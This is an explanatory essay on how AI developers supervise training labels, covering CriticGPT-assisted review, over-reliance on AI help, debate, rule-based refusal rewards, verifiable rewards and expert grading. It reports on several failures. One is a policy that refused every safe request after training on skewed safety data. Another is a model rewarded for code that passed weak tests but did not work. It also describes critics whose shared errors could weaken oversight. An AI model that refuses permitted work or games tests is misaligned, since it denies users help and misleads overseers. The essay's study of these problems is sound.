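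OpenAI summarised this in its announcement by saying that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is the share of cases in which another contractor preferred the assisted review. It doesn't measure how often trainers chose the better answer in a comparison, which is the judgement RLHF uses.

The pattern of editing could mean that contractors had little to add because CriticGPT had already found what they would have found, or that the ready-made list discouraged them from looking further. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

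### Does this repair RLHF?

Helping trainers is meant to produce a better chat model, but the CriticGPT experiments didn't test whether it does. Nobody trained one model on assisted comparisons and another on unassisted ones to see which wrote better code. McAleese and colleagues said this would have been the ideal test but was too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs leads to better labels, and that better labels lead to a better model.

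In the one experiment that tested this directly, showing contractors a critique of each program in a pair of competition programs did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers suspected that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many programs to find a correct one but used only one critique for each program. They had also used an early critic without the search, so a stronger one might still help.

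False alarms can also make a label worse. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes make mistakes after reading about a problem that does not exist. The researchers said that people remove many of these false alarms and that the search can reduce them further, but that the rate was still quite high.

The code answers in the training data were also short, averaging fewer than 400 tokens. The researchers called a single critique a first step towards methods in which models also help people judge the critiques. OpenAI warned that for an extremely complex task, even an expert with a model's help may not be able to judge the answer correctly.

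The most serious problem for training is that the critic may repeat the same mistake to every trainer. Suppose a critic always flags a certain harmless way of writing a loop as dangerous, and trainers compare two equally good programs, only one of which has such a loop. If only 10% of trainers believe the warning and the rest split evenly, 55% will choose the program without the loop. By the earlier arithmetic, with β at 0.05, the best policy would avoid the loop 98% of the time. Trainers working alone make more mistakes, but a mistake that only a few of them make has much less effect on the reward model.

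McAleese and colleagues recognised this risk, writing that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. The risk remains relevant to OpenAI's later models. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write on OpenAI's alignment blog that reward models can learn accidental features of how people labelled the data, including superficial style preferences. Reward models could learn a critic's recurring errors in the same way.

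### From labelling to code review

In June 2024, OpenAI was starting to build AI critics into its labelling. It does not appear to have said whether they became a regular part of how trainers compare answers.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) reported that a newer model reviews every code change inside OpenAI. They wrote that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". That remark was about code review for engineers, so it doesn't settle whether trainers ever used CriticGPT. The newer reviewer can read a whole codebase and run programs, which made it better at finding serious bugs and less prone to false alarms.

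Trębacz and colleagues judge a comment by the expected cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it and the expected cost of a false alarm. Suppose a real bug costs an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. A comment that is right with probability p is worth making if

60p − 10 − 20(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must exceed 37.5%. If checking takes 30 minutes, p must exceed 62.5%.

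They therefore let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a tool that wastes their time. For automatic checks used in training, they accepted more false alarms to catch more bugs, since nobody has to read each warning. A critic for trainers has requirements from both settings, because its output affects training but a person has to read it and decide whether to believe it.

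That decision can be difficult. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to assess comments on code they did not maintain. She had sometimes dismissed a comment on her own old code, then found after an hour's work that it was right.

Engineers revised their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding model, and after 53% of its comments on changes written by people. These figures don't measure the reviewer's accuracy, because a comment that engineers ignored may still have been correct. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, so they could miss the same mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues said they were watching for this and had not yet seen oversight weaken meaningfully. They called over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could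 start treating a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

### Relying too much on the help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measured over-reliance directly. Crowdworkers used web searches to check individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

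The researchers first divided the work by the AI's confidence, keeping its verdict when confidence was fairly high and using the majority vote of several people for the 280 sentences where it was lowest. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than people or the AI achieved alone.

They then tested nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences, giving each to a different group of raters. Only one significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters who saw search results and quotations selected by the AI, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% without help. With this kind of help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

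Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence had two effects that largely cancelled out. When the AI was right, these raters were right up to 86% of the time, more often than raters who saw only the evidence. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, even though the instructions had warned them several times that the AI could mislead them.

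A critique resembles this second kind of help, because it tells the trainer what is wrong and gives reasons. In the CriticGPT experiments, it was already written into the contractor's review. The DeepMind raters were not programmers, though, and the researchers had deliberately chosen sentences on which the AI was unreliable. A critic that is usually right would mislead people less often. Raters who are right 75% of the time would be more accurate if they always followed an AI that is right 88% of the time, but their labels would then only repeat the AI's verdicts.

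The benefit of help also changed with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full help, which included reasoning, a verdict and a confidence level, made raters less accurate on the difficult sentences. A developer that tests an assistant only once, on new trainers, could keep using it after it has begun to make them less accurate.

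AI suggestions can also sway subjective judgements. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels moved towards a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, though its researchers cautioned that specialists might resist them better. An ambiguous task may have no correct answer to check against, so a developer could mistake the resulting agreement for clearer human preferences.

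*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might defer to the AI every time. One remedy is to delay the help. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text labelling, people saw the model's labels only after recording their own, and the model caught some examples they had overlooked. If trainers likewise compared responses before reading a critique, a developer could see which choices they changed afterwards, but each task would take longer.

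### Showing trainers two opposing arguments

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a human judge decides between them. Each model is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to trust a single critic.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether AI debate helps people judge claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, while reading a single AI adviser's case lowered it by 1.3%. People who already held mainstream beliefs gained the most. Language models acting as judges were 78.5% accurate after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

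A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), recorded what people believed before they read the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard from one adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The study also says the benefit carried over to related topics, but the increase there was far from statistically significant.

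Jain and colleagues, however, showed raters two opposing versions of their fact-checker's full output, and the raters were no more accurate than without help. Raters did not over-rely on the AI in this condition, but that may be because they ignored it.

The measured benefit of debate also depends on what it is compared with. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that earlier studies compared debate with an adviser that argued for the correct answer only half the time. A modern chatbot that gives its own honest view is right much more often. In two studies with people, the paper found no overall advantage for structured help over consulting such a chatbot, even when participants in the second study had unrestricted internet access. Its researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which any method had shown an advantage over consulting such a chatbot.

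*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a source of training rewards rather than mainly as help for people, which brings it closer to the question McAleese and colleagues left open. It also cites earlier work on four oversight games. In that work, debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger.

### Approved critics and banned chatbots

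OpenAI plans to give trainers an AI critic, yet contractors on its projects have been dismissed for using AI. This may seem inconsistent, because in both cases a model's judgement can end up in data that is supposed to record a person's.

The main difference between a critic that OpenAI supplies and a chatbot that a contractor uses secretly is how much OpenAI knows. With its own critic, OpenAI knows which model wrote each critique, can record what the trainer kept or deleted, and can compare assisted work with unassisted work. It can also discard the affected comparisons if it later discovers a recurring error. When the contractor uses a chatbot secretly, OpenAI has none of this information and may count the result as an independent human opinion. The contractor may also be pasting a user's private conversation into another company's system.

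Even when a developer has approved an AI critic, trainers may not think about the answer themselves. A trainer who accepts all of the critic's comments without reading the code breaks no rule against outside AI, but contributes as little as one who copies a chatbot's verdict. In the CriticGPT project, more experienced contractors reviewed a random sample of the critique ratings, covering 14% of the typical contractor's tasks. A developer could also occasionally show trainers a critique it knows to be false and count how many accept it.

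## Replacing general comparisons with rules, tests and experts

A trainer who has a critique to read must still weigh everything about two answers and choose one. Developers can avoid some of these comparisons by writing rules, checking results automatically, or asking a model or a specialist a narrower question. OpenAI was already doing this for refusals when it trained GPT-4.

### Written rules for refusals

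OpenAI gave GPT-4 an extra reward from what it called rule-based reward models. Each was a copy of GPT-4 that read an answer from the model being trained, sometimes with the user's prompt, and classified it using a written rubric. The rubric OpenAI published as an example has four classes: a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, an answer with disallowed content, and a safe answer that doesn't refuse.

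OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing prompts that asked for harmful content and for answering prompts the company knew to be safe. The finished model produced disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but that figure reflects all of OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4, so it doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

A later OpenAI study, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), tested a more detailed version on its own. It began from problems with human comparisons. When trainers ranked replies to users who had mentioned self-harm, some favoured replies with the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help users in other countries. Correcting a preference like this, or changing the policy, often means collecting new labels.

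Mu and colleagues broke the policy down into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The total reward was

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. Each φ is one of the language model's probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is a weight.

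To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a dangerous request, these might be a perfect refusal, two clumsy refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights so that better answers scored at least 1 point higher than worse ones. If R_helpful is 1.2 for the forbidden answer and 0.4 for the perfect refusal, the rules must add at least 1.8 points more to the refusal than to the forbidden answer. The loss for that pair is then zero, whereas training with the Bradley–Terry loss would keep widening the gap.

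People labelled only 518 answers for this system, which the researchers used to refine the language model's instructions. The largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the smallest.

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. Researchers who did not know which version had written an answer judged the results:

| Source of safety training | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
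|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-trained model scored 97.1 on a combined measure that weights the two columns equally, compared with 91.7 for the model trained on human data. But the model trained on human data was safer. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, three automatic tools found disallowed content in 4–5% of the rule-trained model's answers and in about 1% or less of the other model's. A developer more worried about harmful answers than about unnecessary refusals could reasonably choose the human data.

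The first model trained on the human data refused every safe request in the researchers' tests. Only a third of the safe prompts in that data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model was trained on too few comparisons in which a refusal lost. Safety data made up just 1% of its comparisons, but this gap was enough to make the policy refuse safe requests. The researchers added the missing refusals by hand and trained again, and the table shows the results for the retrained model. They would not have needed these examples with rules, because the language model penalises an unnecessary refusal whenever the policy writes one.

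With this method, trainers no longer judge refusals case by case. People still set the policy, and trainers' comparisons still determine what counts as helpful. Mu and colleagues expected rules to be harder to apply to subjective work such as essays. They suggested using rules for simple requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human comparisons for qualities such as coherence.

### AI judges and general principles

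An AI judge can also work from much broader instructions. In Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using a list of general principles called a constitution. One principle might be to choose the less harmful answer. The developer then trains a reward model on both these AI-made comparisons and human data. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) classes this method as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

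People write the principles, but how they apply in each case depends on the model's interpretation. Mu and colleagues objected that this leaves the model a lot of discretion over what counts as harmful. Human trainers with equally vague instructions would have the same discretion, but a single AI judge, like a single AI critic, applies the same interpretation to every pair of responses.

Whether an AI judge can stand in for people depends partly on how often it agrees with them. In OpenAI's *GDPval* evaluation, professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate these choices. It agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 71% of the time.

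The difference in accuracy may be larger than five points. Under the same assumptions as for InstructGPT's trainers, professionals who agree with each other 71% of the time are each right about 82% of the time, and a grader that agrees with them 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time. If the grader has learned the professionals' shared mistakes, its real accuracy could be even lower. This grader was also trained on experts' comparisons, so its result is weak evidence about a judge that has only a list of principles.

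### Rewards from tests and final answers

For some tasks, a developer doesn't need a judge. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare it with the policy's final answer and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, a program can run unit tests, which call the new code with chosen inputs and check the outputs. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers used it to train the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

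In a common version of the training, the policy attempts each problem several times, and the developer compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and four of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Training makes the four correct attempts more likely, because they scored 0.75 above average, and the other 12 less likely, because they scored 0.25 below. The group average replaces the value function used in PPO, so the developer doesn't need to train a second network to predict scores.

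Checking answers with a program avoids most of the difficulties trainers have with long technical answers. A trainer comparing two ten-page solutions has to follow both arguments, while a program that checks the final number takes the same time however long the working is. Tiredness, gaps in a trainer's knowledge and a confident tone in the answer can't affect the result. People still choose the problems and supply the reference answers or tests, but one reference answer can be used to score any number of attempts.

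An automatic check covers only what the developer chose to test. A solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a model that guesses on a four-option question is rewarded a quarter of the time. Weak tests are a bigger problem for code. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, people approved a larger share of its programs, but the share that worked barely rose.

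Very hard problems may provide no training signal. If the policy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all 16 attempts fail about 85% of the time. Every attempt then scores the same, so training does not favour any of them. A human trainer could still have said which failed attempt was the most promising.

The method also needs something to check against, and many requests to chatbots have no reference answer. For example, there is no stored correct reply to a grieving user. Good advice about whether to change jobs depends on what the user values, and its results may not be clear for years.

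A program can check some features of open-ended writing, but usually superficial ones. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, extracted 8,887 checkable requirements from about 5,000 prompts. Nearly a third were for text that the answer must contain, and most of the others concerned the opening words, forbidden text, or the number of words or paragraphs. None of these checks can establish whether an answer is true or well argued. In the Moon example, a program that enforced the two-sentence limit would pass all four answers, including D, which is false.

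### Criteria written for each prompt

Weng and colleagues wanted a reward for open-ended work that would be almost as explicit as a test. Before training starts, GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight. A smaller model writes programs to check any explicit limits, such as a word count.

During training, another model marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. It also gives the whole answer a score out of ten. The reward is

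R = (s_r + s_c + αs_g) / (2 + α),

where s_r is the weighted average of the criteria, s_c is the share of automatic checks passed, s_g is the overall score divided by ten, and α sets how much the overall score counts. If a prompt has no explicit limits, s_c drops out and the 2 becomes a 1.

Suppose the rubric for the Moon question has three criteria. The answer should say that the Moon does not really get bigger (weight 3), explain why it looks bigger (weight 2) and give the reader a way to check (weight 1). With invented overall scores and α at 1, the four answers receive these rewards:

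| Answer | Criteria (s_r) | Two-sentence limit (s_c) | Overall score (s_g) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, with a way to check | 1.00 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| B: correct explanation, wrong distance | 0.83 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| C: "It is an optical illusion" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| D: magnifying air | 0.00 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

B gives the distance in the wrong unit but loses no points on the criteria, because none of them covers the distance. The mistake can lower B's overall score only if the judging model detects it. D gets most of its reward for keeping to two sentences.

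This method uses no human comparisons or reference answers and needs no separately trained reward model. People still write GPT-5's instructions on what makes a good criterion. Human judgement probably also enters indirectly, since the developers of GPT-5 and the judging model likely used some human feedback in training.

Breaking an answer into criteria can lose information. On *RewardBench 2*, which tests whether a reward picks answers that researchers have verified, the criteria alone scored 77.0. The same judging model scored 80.0 when it rated whole answers. Combining the two methods raised the score to 84.7, and adding the automatic checks raised it to 85.1.

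The checks helped more on prompts with explicit limits, evidently because a language model can judge a piece of writing without reliably counting its paragraphs. Weng and colleagues took 100 such prompts and selected the answer with the highest reward from 16 for each. The selected answer met every limit 48.0% of the time without the checks and 69.5% of the time with them.

To test the reward in training, the researchers started from a seven-billion-parameter model that averaged 40.3 on three benchmarks. Training it with their full reward raised the average to 49.9, compared with 44.2 for an existing reward model trained on preference data. Nearly all of this advantage came from the two benchmarks for following precise instructions. On the writing benchmark, where much of the quality is a matter of judgement, the scores were almost the same, at 59.3 and 58.7. Replacing comparisons therefore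 helped most where the user's requirements were explicit.

The evidence that people prefer the results is limited. Weng and colleagues chose 150 prompts and had three people compare the seven-billion-parameter model's answers from before and after training. The three were unpaid volunteers without special expertise, recruited internally. Four AI models also compared the same answers.

| Majority verdict | People | AI judges |
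|---|---|---|
| Trained model better | 76 | 95 |
| Tie | 61 | 35 |
| Original model better | 13 | 20 |

When they had a preference, people chose the trained model 85% of the time and the AI judges chose it 83% of the time, but people called far more ties. These totals don't show whether the two groups preferred the same answers, because they are consistent with any rate of agreement on individual prompts from 14% to 83%. Weng and colleagues describe the exercise as a diagnostic check and say that stronger conclusions would need a larger study with experts.

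### Specialists judging professional work

Even with a rubric, someone has to know whether a treatment plan is safe. OpenAI brought in specialists for two evaluations it published in 2025, HealthBench and GDPval. Both measure finished models, and neither supplied training data for the GPT-4 series, but they show how people with relevant knowledge judge complex answers.

For HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for individual medical conversations, and GPT-4.1, a GPT-4-series model, judged whether each answer met them. *Health-SCORE* (2026), a study of training rewards for medical models, reports that OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading on 60,896 examples. In five of seven themes, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did. It ranked in the top half of physicians in six themes and above the bottom third in all seven.

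These results concern only whether an answer meets a criterion that a physician has already written. Physicians still made the harder judgement of what a good answer must contain. If their criteria omitted a dangerous drug interaction, GPT-4.1 could apply every criterion perfectly and still approve a harmful answer. A grader can also match the average physician on questions where physicians often disagree.

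Specialists' criteria can also be used to test models trained on other criteria. *Health-SCORE* trains models with rewards based on criteria designed to be cheaper to apply at scale, then tests them against the physicians' criteria. Testing them on the criteria used in training would have been circular.

GDPval also uses comparisons, but has experts make them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created its 1,320 tasks from real work in 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the results can include spreadsheets, slides and designs. For 220 of these tasks, other experts ranked two or more pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them, and explained their choices. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

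Even with that much time and experience, the experts agreed only 71% of the time, close to the 72.6% for InstructGPT's trainers. The rates aren't directly comparable, because GDPval's tasks are much longer and the experts also judged style, format and relevance. But the result shows that even specialists given an hour often disagree about which of two complex pieces of work is better.

The time experts need would also make this kind of grading hard to use for training. OpenAI took three outputs from each model for each of the 220 tasks, and three experts graded each output. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about one person's working year at an hour each. At that pace, one comparison for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data would take one person more than sixteen years.

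Presentation influenced the experts too. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for the look of its documents and slides, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, including its formatting, experts preferred its output five percentage points more often. Favoring better presentation isn't necessarily a mistake, since readable slides are part of professional work. But a reward model trained on these choices would still have to learn how to weigh layout against accuracy.

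The experts may sometimes have recognised a model by its style, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The tasks also came with full instructions, while much professional work involves finding out what the client needs. Patwardhan and colleagues released their automated grader because expert grading is expensive, but said it was not a full substitute for the experts.

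### Where human comparisons remained in 2026

Researchers outside the large AI companies still described human feedback as the standard method in 2026. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) called RLHF the dominant technique for aligning pretrained models with human goals and values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* said that most providers depend on it heavily but disclose little about the process. Because of this, neither paper can show how many new comparisons the companies were collecting.

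*Rufus-Air* (2026), published in September, describes a recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. The recipe includes an RLHF stage, but its developers collected no new human comparisons for it. They used an existing open reward model from the Skywork series and subtracted a penalty for long answers. They took their prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, but did not train on the choices people had made there. They only analysed those choices beforehand, and found that the reward model gave the preferred answers higher scores on average.

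Reusing a reward model saves the cost of hiring trainers, but the new model inherits whatever the original judges missed. The lack of new comparisons also increases the risk of over-optimisation.

Developers also used human comparisons to check models after training. Weng and colleagues did not use their volunteers' choices in the reward. OpenAI still recommended expert comparison as the way to grade GDPval when it released the evaluation in 2025.

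The leaked Project Lily documents suggest that OpenAI also kept paying people to judge tone and manner, which unit tests cannot measure. It is unclear how OpenAI used their ratings.
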